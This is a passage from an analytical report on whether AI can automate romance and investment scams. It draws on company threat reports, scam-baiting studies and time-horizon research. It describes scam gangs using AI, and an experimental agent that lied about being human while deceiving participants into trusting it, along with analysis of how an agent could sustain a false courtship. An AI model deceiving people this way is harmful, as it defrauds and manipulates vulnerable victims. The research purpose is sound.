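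| Voice and video | People, some with face-swapping software (Gressel and colleagues) | People, on the dating apps (Anthropic, September) |
| Extraction | People, with AI translating and drafting (OpenAI, February) | People, with AI translating and drafting (OpenAI, February) |
| Laundering | People (Gressel and colleagues) | No reported change |
| Supervision | People, with AI for office work (OpenAI, October) | Shared: software watches workers and writes reports (C4ADS, February) |

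AI has taken over more of the work, mostly at the opening stage and in casual companionship. In extraction, the 2026 cases look much like those of early 2025. A human closer still does this work, now with a better writing assistant.

The operations that most resemble scam compounds changed surprisingly little. Models improved a great deal between February 2025 and July 2026, yet the Poipet gang used ChatGPT for much the same things as its predecessors. If weak models had been the only obstacle, one might expect more change. The Chinese studio, which had no captive workforce to keep busy and built its business around software from the start, automated three-quarters of its profiles, although it was also attempting something easier. Gangs may also be slow to reorganise, in which case the effect of the 2026 models would not show until 2027.

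### What an AI company cannot see

Each company sees only what passes through its own models. In the dating-app case, the studio used different suppliers for different jobs. The maker of the small model that suggested replies would have seen people chatting with some AI help, and the supplier of the image model would have seen a request for portraits. Only Anthropic's records showed thousands of personas running by themselves. OpenAI's cases may have the same gap. A gang that translates with ChatGPT could be running its automated chats on another company's model, and OpenAI would see only the translation.

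Open-weight models leave no records with their developer. Anthropic's September publication includes an example from outside fraud, a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. A consultant used Claude to write the software, but the finished system ran entirely on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. A fraud gang with capable programmers could do the same. CloudSeven's code already allowed for more than 20 models and providers, so a user who lost access to one could switch to another.

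Published cases also leave out accounts that a company fails to catch, and the most careful gangs are presumably the hardest to catch. The dating-app studio reached Claude through resellers in China that supplied and rotated accounts. All these gaps hide automation, so there is probably more of it than a count of published cases suggests.

The choice of what to publish biases the evidence in the other direction. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI included Date Bait in its executive summary partly because it was unusual. A network of 4,700 artificial daters is worth writing up, but yet another account that translated love messages from Chinese is not, unless it adds something new. A reader who counted cases would conclude that automation was spreading quickly, when the companies might only have had little new to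 report about translation.

There is no way to calculate how far these two biases cancel out, but they don't undermine evidence that something exists. One well-documented case is enough to show that an AI system can run thousands of romantic chats at once for paying users who have been deceived, though not whether such operations make up 1 per cent of romance fraud or 20 per cent. The lack of any published case of fully automated extraction is even weaker evidence, because there would also be no published cases if such scams ran on open-weight models.

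The figures in threat reports also call for caution. OpenAI estimated that Date Bait was defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers typed and warns that it could not verify their claims. Some of that text was status reports on staff and victims, and workers who face punishment for missing a quota have a strong incentive to make such reports look good.

### A thousand conversations with scammers

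Researchers can also investigate who is writing scam messages by replying to them. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, did this with CHATTERBOX, a system in which an LLM played 37 invented victims. The victims' accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky shared and liked posts, and waited for strangers to write. People checked the system's side of each conversation at least once every ten messages from the scammer. Over seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scam accounts made contact, and the researchers conversed with 568 of them. Excluding the shortest chats, the conversations lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days.

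Signs of AI were rare. One scammer sent the supposed victim a request to improve a sentence, evidently meant for a chatbot. Of 13 audio files, four were artificial clips of Elon Musk's voice. The other nine were genuine recordings, and in some the speaker wished the victim good night or addressed them by name.

Two of the researchers, Daniel Spokoyny and Nikolai Vogler, later founded the fraud-prevention company BeeSafe AI with Ariana Mirian. In August 2026, Mirian told a security conference in Las Vegas that they had followed more than 1,000 scam conversations, which lasted seven or eight days on average. The scammers were not using AI much, according to SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*. "For the most part, it's still humans on the other end," Mirian said. Some voice files might have been artificial, but most pictures and videos were real and had been stolen from elsewhere.

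This is compatible with the daily use of ChatGPT by all 34 insiders, because BeeSafe receives the messages but cannot observe how they are written. An operator who pastes in ChatGPT's answer looks like an operator with good English. Mirian's finding is therefore about full automation, and even there it depends partly on bots giving themselves away. A badly built bot will eventually do so, but a good one might get through a week of small talk undetected. In more than 1,000 conversations, the researchers would probably have noticed if badly built bots were running a large share, but they could have missed a modest number of good ones.

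The scammers' habits offer some further support. Many asked whether the victim was a real person, and a fifth of the conversations included a request for a selfie. A few used "alaye", a code word that Nigerian scammers use to recognise one another and avoid wasting time. Spokoyny and colleagues took the probing questions as a sign that scammers weigh whether a conversation is worth continuing. A person keeping up a hundred chats has to do that, while software that can easily answer everyone has less need to, although its developer might have copied the questions from an old script.

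BeeSafe's commercial interest makes the finding somewhat more believable. According to the start-up investor Y Combinator's page *BeeSafe AI*, the company offers its services to financial companies, cryptocurrency exchanges and telephone networks that face this sort of fraud. BeeSafe would therefore gain from reporting a surge in AI scammers, but Mirian reported that this had not happened. She warned that it could, because AI would let one person run scams worldwide "for just a few bucks".

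The 2025 study's sample has its own limits. The invented victims wrote only in English, on two networks, and the study counted anyone who approached them, whether from a Cambodian compound or a flat in Lagos. It also missed scams that wait for victims to come to them, such as the Chinese studio's 4,700 artificial daters, which users met inside the studio's own apps.

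## Can AI keep up a false relationship for a week or longer?

Gressel and colleagues built an AI agent to test whether it could make small talk for a week without being detected. Their 22 participants each chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers, one a person and the other the AI. They thought that both were people and that the study was about how relationships form online. By the end they trusted the AI more than the person, and more of them did what it asked.

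### Seven days on WhatsApp

The participants were 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, drawn from the first author's university and its networks. They agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic. Each posed as an invented person of the opposite sex to the participant. The AI played a software engineer from Mumbai for the women and a social media consultant from Delhi for the men.

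Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI's messages, and GPT-4o summarised the chats. For each reply, the agent relied on the most recent messages and a summary of each earlier day, not the full chat history. The researchers also had to add software that made the agent text like a person and start conversations.

The agent forgot one participant's name and introduced itself to someone it already knew, but people readily accepted its apologies for being forgetful. Some participants briefly suspected an AI, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided they were talking to a person. One asked the agent directly whether it was using AI to answer, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," this participant said after learning the truth.

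On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants and the human partner 18 per cent. Participants then rated both partners on several standard scales of trust and connection. The AI had a higher overall trust score, which was the average of those scales, with a p-value of 0.007. If people in general trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least that large would turn up in about seven experiments in a thousand.

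### The trust gap is firmer than the app gap

The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004), which includes confiding in someone and expecting them to listen. It was less clear on felt connection (p = 0.020). The AI also led on reliability and on trust in online communication, but chance could more easily explain those margins (p = 0.076 and 0.085). Making five comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance, so a common correction lowers the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. Emotional trust and the overall score both meet that threshold. With 22 people, the size of the AI's lead is uncertain, but the lead was probably real.

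The result for the app is less secure. The percentages correspond to about 10 people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value for it. Because every participant dealt with both partners, the right calculation ignores anyone who treated the two alike, and looks only at those who installed one app and refused the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those people was as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. This is McNemar's exact test, and its result depends on how many people installed both apps, which the paper doesn't report. There are five possibilities:

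| Installed both apps | Installed only the AI's | Installed only the human's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Only the first of these falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. Someone who installs one stranger's app is probably more willing to install another's, so the correct row may well be near the top of the table. But if even one person installed only the human's app, the result would no longer be significant.

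The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the human and a productivity tool from the AI, each with its own pretext. A productivity tool is a natural recommendation from a freelance software engineer, and some people don't want a puzzle game. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have shown whether this difference affected the results.

Ten of the 32 people enrolled in the main study withdrew before the end. The researchers attributed this to lack of time or interest, not to any harm, but a real scam fails if the victim loses interest. If all ten had stayed and refused both apps, the rates would have been 31 per cent and 13 per cent. The participants who remained had also promised to chat every day, so the experiment can't show whether the AI would have held the attention of someone free to stop replying.

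Installing a free app is also a small favour. It takes a few seconds, and participants knew that a university was running the study. The researchers chose this request because they could not ethically take people's money, and they warn against treating the 46 per cent as a prediction of financial loss.

### The people the AI beat were not scammers

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud that uses AI, cites the experiment as direct evidence that AI "already outperforms human operators" at building trust and gaining compliance over a long period. The human partners were recruits from the first author's university, who chatted as part of their ordinary work after six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues note that the recruits lacked a real scammer's months of practice and the desperation of someone under threat, and probably did less well than a syndicate's scammers would.

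These recruits may be more like real operators than they seem. Many operators are also beginners working from a script, and Koorimannil had at most nine minutes a day for each victim, while the university's recruits chatted with people who had agreed to at least 15 minutes a day. A tired captive with a hundred chats open could plausibly do worse than the recruits did. But real operators also have ChatGPT. A gang deciding whether to automate would compare an AI agent working alone with a person who uses AI, and the experiment didn't include that comparison.

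The number of human partners also matters. If three or four people played the human role for all 22 participants, one dull conversationalist could have lowered a large share of the human scores. The statistics treat the 22 participants as independent evidence about people in general, but their scores might mostly reflect those few partners.

Some of the AI's lead may have come from attention more than skill. Participants typically sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to it. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company almost addictive. An agent can answer everybody within minutes without tiring, and a human partner with more time might have done as well. This hardly weakens the finding, because a gang wouldn't care whether its victims responded to skill or to patience.

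When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers think this was mostly hindsight, with participants reinterpreting oddities they had explained away at the time. That is plausible, but the oddities must have been there to reinterpret. Participants could also compare two partners, which a victim with one suitor can't do. The deception seems to have lasted until the reveal because nobody had given participants a reason to look for an AI. Real victims sometimes do get a reason, such as a warning from a bank or a relative.

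The experiment used models from early 2025, which their developers have long since replaced. It is more likely to underestimate than overestimate what AI can do now, at least if newer models don't refuse to play the part.

### Forty-six days with a scammer

The best evidence of an AI passing as a person for more than a week comes from CHATTERBOX, the system in which an LLM played the victim. Spokoyny and colleagues report that its longest conversation lasted 46 days and 487 messages. An earlier pilot version kept a scammer talking for 28 days, and when the researchers ended the chat, the scammer wrote, "I'm very worried about you." Scammers know more about false identities than almost anyone, and most of them tested the victim's identity, so it is impressive that an LLM held their interest for so long.

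But the LLM's task was easier than a groomer's. The scammer led the conversation and had a strong financial motive to believe the victim was real. The research team could also rewrite replies before they were sent, which was useful because early versions of the model, without a clock, had wished scammers good morning in the evening and failed to notice that days had passed. The conversations were also short, averaging 44 messages.

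The Chinese studio that used Claude to populate its dating apps had no team approving replies, but two weeks of sparse messages provide little evidence about whether AI can keep up a daily courtship.

### Months with a chatbot that people know is a chatbot

Millions of people already talk to AI companions, and some do so for a long time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 331 were still using it. Even if everyone who didn't answer the second survey had quit, 28 per cent of the original group were still users after about a year. Among the 331, the number who described their use as companionship rose from 173 to 217. It is uncertain how many had stayed with a single character, so this is evidence of a lasting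 habit more than of lasting relationships.

People's attraction to an AI changes over time, and a one-week test would miss this. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. People's feeling that the AI understood them also declined by almost two points a week, but their sadness when conversations ended grew by about the same amount, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

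If false relationships follow the same course, then Gressel's experiment tested the AI when it was near its most charming, and its lead over a human partner might shrink in the second month. But a scammer needs the victim to be attached when the closer takes over, and attachment grew, so a victim may still find it hard to give up an AI that has become slightly boring.

Other trials found weaker bonds. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which daily chats with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships and were less habit-forming than word games. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week study of 296 new students. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and another chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers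 had designed as an ideal supportive friend. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' did, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. They were also the most likely to keep texting afterwards.

This result and Gressel's can both be true, even though they look like opposites, because the students knew that Sam was software. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that a chatbot gives them no chance to. Someone who believes the chatbot is a lonely engineer in Mumbai does get that chance, because they think they are looking after him. Deception may therefore let an AI meet a need that an honest chatbot doesn't. No study has tested this directly by giving the same chatbot to two groups and telling only one of them what it is. That experiment would be worth running for a month.

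Studies in which people know they are talking to a chatbot are also weak evidence of how much forgetting would damage a false relationship. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with an AI on five consecutive days. For some, the AI had summaries of their earlier sessions, and for others it started afresh each day. People's sense of closeness depended more on repeated contact than on whether the AI could use what they had told it. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that access to past chats made no difference to how likeable or engaging an AI was. But people who aren't alarmed when a chatbot forgets what they said would be alarmed if a fiancé forgot that their father had died.

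### What a two-month relationship asks of memory

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from a company called Quis Lab, measured how often chatting with an AI companion requires memory. It used the complete chats of ten consenting people, 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. Only 3.4 per cent of the messages people sent depended on something outside the current exchange. For those that did, the oldest message needed was typically about 2,000 messages back.

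If a victim sends 40 messages a day (an invented figure), about ten messages in the first week would depend on the more distant past, and about 80 over two months. The true number for the first week is probably lower, because such messages were concentrated in the longest relationships. A week-long test therefore contains few of them, and the facts they depend on are never far back. The longest CHATTERBOX conversation had 487 messages in total, so nothing in it could have depended on something said 2,000 messages earlier.

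Finding those facts is difficult for software. The five most recent messages almost always contained what an ordinary reply needed, but they did so only 2 per cent of the time in the distant cases. A keyword search found what was needed in 25 per cent of those cases. A model that can read a million tokens (fragments of words) at once could take in any of the ten histories whole, but it would still have to recognise when the past mattered. The detectors that Behnam and colleagues tested did barely better than chance at this. When the researchers gave a model ten earlier messages chosen without regard to the conversation, it brought up the past in 61 per cent of the replies that did not need it.

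Models also tend to invent details. Three recent systems, including one that ran Claude Opus 5.5, read each person's full history and described their character. They recovered most of what the researchers' own description contained, but for every hundred correct details they added 70 to 80 that it did not support. In a false relationship, a victim would be more worried by a suitor who confidently mentions something they never told him than by one who forgets what they said.

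It is hard to say how much these errors would matter in a scam. Gressel's participants forgave a partner who forgot their name, and a lonely person may be flattered by a suitor who keeps mentioning the past. Human operators also make such mistakes, particularly when several share one persona. A fair test would compare AI with an operator handling a hundred other chats, but nobody has measured how often such an operator gets details of a victim's life wrong.

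### Staying the same person

A false suitor also has to keep the same character. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, gave seven LLMs characters to play in conversations of 18 turns. The models described themselves in character throughout, but observers saw the character fade from the way they talked. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing characters slipped back towards their ordinary manner over long dialogues, and did so more in conversations with a goal than in others. Grooming is friendly chat with a goal behind it, so the amount of slipping may fall somewhere in between.

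An LLM's slide back into its ordinary manner might be less damaging in a romance than elsewhere, because that manner is attentive and upbeat, which is roughly what Gressel's participants liked. But an LLM is well-informed about everything, which made some of them suspicious. *Persistent Personas?* also found that characters behaved more safely as a dialogue went on, so a model that had complied in the first week might comply less readily in the fifth.

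A long conversation doesn't always make an AI lose its character. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 leading models through very long programming sessions and found that some drifted from their usual character almost at once, while one hardly changed. Summarising the session so far did not reliably restore a model's character. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that models were no more likely to lose their character after 15 repeated exchanges than after one. The loss depended instead on whether the model still had its standing instructions. Programming is very different from courtship, and 15 exchanges are far fewer than two months would involve, but these results suggest that an AI's character need not wear away steadily with every message.

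A more relevant test is ANCHOR, described by Behnam and colleagues, which examined companion chatbots across 2,008 conversations and 27 characters. The chatbots' recall of the user's state was near chance under all three memory arrangements tested. Such poor recall is a problem for a companion chatbot and would be a bigger one for a chatbot pretending to be in love.

### From one week to two months

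Most research on manipulation by AI agents has not addressed whether they can keep up a false relationship for a week or longer. For *Agentic Relationship Harm*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) wrote 110 requests and gave them to an agent running on a small open-weight model. Half were written as if from people trying to manipulate someone, and half as if from people who feared that someone was manipulating them. The study measured whether the agent would help, but not whether its help would work on anyone, let alone for weeks.

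A proper test would have to deceive people for two months, and an ethics board would probably not allow that. Gressel and colleagues stopped at seven days to limit the attachment that participants might form. Whether AI can keep up a false relationship for two months is therefore still unknown, and the indirect evidence is mixed. People can stay attached to software for months and forgive many of its faults. But AI's known weaknesses in memory and judgment matter mostly after the first week, when a victim has more to lose and friends have had more time to raise doubts.

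The evidence is much better for a single week. An agent built on models from early 2025 kept up a false friendship with people who were probably more comfortable with technology than most victims, and they trusted it more than a moderately trained person. The experiment was small and needs repeating, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is incapable of grooming. Some gangs, like Koorimannil's, don't need two months.

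## Is grooming a victim a long-horizon task?

Forecasters usually measure the length of a task by the hours of work in it. By that measure, grooming one victim over two months may take a person little more than a working day. The argument from the payroll is based on the calendar time instead, which makes the courtship look like a long task that AI can't yet carry through.

### How METR measures a task

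The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for a computer), takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about an hour. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. For most of the tasks, the length is the average time taken by the skilled professionals who succeeded.

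AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S, to the decline:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80 per cent chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter, so an agent that managed half of all two-hour tasks could manage 80 per cent of tasks only if they took a person no more than 20 to 30 minutes.

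METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The figures for 2026

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR (2026) had just enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more, and METR later warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

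*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

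Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report which estimated that the best public models of early 2026 could complete tasks about 12 hours long with 50 per cent success, but only tasks about an hour and a half long with 80 per cent success. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical critique from 2026, found that human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and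 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

AI agents have scored lower on real work than on METR's tests. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The kind of task mattered a great deal as well as the length, since the agents did 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon for real work and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those real-work horizons as 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Some of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done, an objection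 that Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach 80 per cent.

We can't assume that any of these figures apply to courtship. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and it has no suite of tasks that tests whether an agent can make someone fall in love.

### Two months of chat, in hours

Suppose the scammer sends Martin, the invented dentist from Ohio, 1,000 messages over 60 days, or about 17 a day. If each message takes half a minute, including the time to read Martin's reply, the grooming takes 8 hours and 20 minutes of work in total.

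Real cases suggest similar or smaller totals. Koorimannil had at most nine minutes a day for each victim, which would come to nine hours over two months. Under his four-day deadline, he had at most 36 minutes for each. The longest conversation Spokoyny and colleagues recorded had 487 messages over 46 days. If the scammer wrote half of them at the same speed, writing them took about two hours.

Most of the calendar time is therefore waiting, which is harder for a person than for software. An agent with a clock and a record of the chat is unaffected by a three-day silence. Measured in hours of work, the courtship is within the 50 per cent horizon for software in early 2026, but far beyond the 80 per cent horizon.

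Grooming a victim may not even count as an eight-hour task in METR's sense. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. The messages in a courtship have to be written in order, since each answers the last, but gangs still split the work between people. Several men take turns playing the same soldier, and a closer takes over the conversation with a woman who has been writing to the same persona for weeks. A newcomer can take over after reading some notes and the recent messages.

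The notes would be short, covering Martin's daughters, his practice and his savings, along with the suitor's invented job and the holiday she has promised him. In a week, Gressel and colleagues' agent won more trust than its human rivals while working from little more than recent messages and daily summaries. By contrast, METR's typical long task might be debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

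So few steps probably depend on much earlier ones. At the rate that Behnam and colleagues found in companion chats, 1,000 messages from Martin over two months would require his suitor to recall something from before the current exchange about 34 times. Those moments are difficult for AI, and staying consistent gets harder as the notes grow, because every invented fact limits what the suitor can say next and Martin can scroll up to check. But retrieving old facts and staying consistent with them is a much smaller problem than planning two months of dependent work.

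### When a message goes wrong

Suppose again that any bad message ends the relationship. If 99.9 per cent of the suitor's messages are acceptable, the chance of sending 1,000 messages without a bad one is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent.

But most bad messages don't end a relationship. If the suitor can repair nine slips in ten with an apology or an excuse, only one message in 10,000 ends the relationship, and the chance that it survives 1,000 messages rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. In general, if each of n messages has a chance p of being a slip and the suitor repairs a share r of slips, the relationship survives with probability (1 − p(1 − r))^n. The table gives the results for 1,000 messages.

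| Acceptable messages | No slips repaired | 9 in 10 repaired | 99 in 100 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Cutting the share of mistakes that go unrepaired by a factor of ten helps exactly as much as cutting the number of mistakes by a factor of ten. An agent that makes a mistake once in a hundred messages does well with a victim who forgives almost everything, though it would be hopeless with one who forgave nothing.

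But Martin may not forgive every slip. Suppose he overlooks two and leaves at the third. An agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time makes one slip on average, and gets through about 92 times in 100. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time makes about ten, and gets through about three times in 1,000. So if the victim keeps count, repairing mistakes can save an agent that seldom slips, but will rarely save one that slips often.

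The sums also depend on slips being independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper from October 2026, describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. A model that reasoned before answering stayed fairly steady up to turn 100. The paper also warns that asking a model to reconsider can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A model posing as a suitor might, for example, apologise for forgetting something it had remembered correctly.

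The risk of failure also varies from message to message. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined whether agents fail at a constant rate. If they did, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter, which suggests that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. METR's results for GPT-5 also support this. On tasks close to the limit of its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

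The difficulty of a courtship is probably uneven in the same way. An AI agent could send nine hundred good-morning messages with little risk of failure, but a request for a live video call or questions from a sceptical relative might defeat it every time. If so, the number of hard moments matters more than the number of messages, and a gang could keep a person on hand for those moments, as the Chinese dating-app studio did for video calls.

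### Why a victim is easier than a program

A small mistake is more likely to ruin a program than to ruin the scammer's relationship with Martin. A wrong assumption written into a program on Monday is still there on Friday, and the program won't work until someone fixes it. Martin wants the relationship to be real, so he will often come up with an excuse for the mistake himself. Participants in the week-long experiment did this when the agent forgot a name, but they had no money at stake, and real victims may become less patient once they do.

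Martin also corrects errors without being asked. If his suitor thinks his operation is on Thursday, he will tell her it is on Tuesday, and her next message can use the right date. Someone who replies every few minutes gives the agent a steady supply of corrections.

Programming is also easier for an agent because it can run the code, read the error message and undo the change, whereas Martin may take offence without saying so and stop replying. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information, and found worse results on "messier" tasks even after allowing for length. The lack of feedback may also make it harder to train models for grooming. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success, is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable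 Tasks* (2026) notes that it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Success in a courtship is both until the victim sends money.

For small slips, the victim's forgiveness probably outweighs the poor feedback, because the agent doesn't have to notice a slip that the victim has already excused. The gang can also tolerate many failures, since it expects to lose most of the people it contacts. An agent that kept half of its victims attached might be profitable, whereas hardly any company would accept a payroll program that worked half the time. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore more relevant for grooming, and the 80 per cent horizon, or a stricter one, is more relevant for work where a single failure does serious damage.

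### A hundred Martins

There is also a good case that grooming is a long-horizon task, because the operator has a hundred people in the chat list. Somebody has to decide which of them deserve attention, move them from one platform to another, replace banned accounts, and judge when each victim is ready to hear about an investment. These decisions affect one another, and a ban on one account can end dozens of courtships. Victims will not correct a bad plan, and a request for money made a week too early may not look like a mistake until the victim has gone.

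Researchers have built tests of this kind of work using legal businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and refilling it. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) puts the length of a run at roughly two thousand messages, about as many as Martin and his suitor exchange. Most of the steps are easy, yet in one run of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and so could not restock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, sent urgent emails to imaginary executives, and declared the business closed. When fees kept coming, it called them unauthorised.

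A single false belief about a delivery caused all of this. In a courtship of the same length, the other person would probably have pointed out the mistake within minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's collapse shows why the number of messages is a bad guide to a task's difficulty, though it is poor evidence of what models can do now, since that model dates from 2024.

Later tests are harder. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests, which is a little closer to running a business whose platforms want to shut it down. E-Commerce Bench has up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026) justifies such tests on the grounds that most evaluations end with a finished task or conversation, whereas a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. A gang's choices about accounts and victims also have lasting effects. A scam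 operation would be harder to run than any of these simulated businesses in at least one respect, because it has to hide from the police.

Running an operation also takes judgment, and models are still worse at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own staff could use. According to Faisal, the staff found none of the designs good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A gang's standards may be lower, but deciding which of a hundred lonely people to spend the week on is more like this work than like replying to any one of them.

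But a gang doesn't have to give the whole operation to a single agent. Ordinary software can keep the list of victims and record who has spoken to whom, as the tools that C4ADS examined already do, and a few managers can make the plans. Automating every courtship would then require almost no long-horizon agency from the AI.

The stages of a scam differ in how much long-horizon agency they need. Opening messages need almost none. Grooming takes some memory and consistency, but its steps are short and most mistakes do little damage. Extraction needs more, because the sums on the fake trading site have to match what the closer has promised and a mistake can ruin the whole scam, although much of the difficulty is in persuading a frightened person. Running the operation is the real long-horizon work. Most compound workers do the opening and grooming, so most of the people the argument counts as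 evidence that AI lacks long-horizon agency are doing jobs that need little of it.

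## Can AI improvise the persuasion that gets the money?

The closer tells Martin, the invented dentist, that he must pay a fee before he can withdraw his profits. Martin may ask why the fee can't come out of his balance, say that his daughter thinks the site is a fraud, stop replying for a day, or insist on seeing his girlfriend's face. The closer has to judge how worried he is, find an answer that fits everything he has already heard, and get him to pay while he still has doubts. Insiders say this work is too critical to automate, but that doesn't show whether an AI could do it.

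Researchers have tested AI on parts of the job, mostly by text and for small sums, and it has usually done well. They know much less about how well it does on phone and video calls.

### Paying people to mislead

Most early studies compared AI with people who had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compares it with people who were paid to persuade. In the main experiment, 888 of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. The other 354 earned money for persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. Some quiz takers chatted with one of these human persuaders, some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and some worked alone. Those with a partner knew that it might be a person or an AI, and that its advice might not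 help.

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people chose that answer 46 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent when a human did. People working alone got 70 per cent of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when a person was trying to mislead them and to 55 per cent when Claude was.

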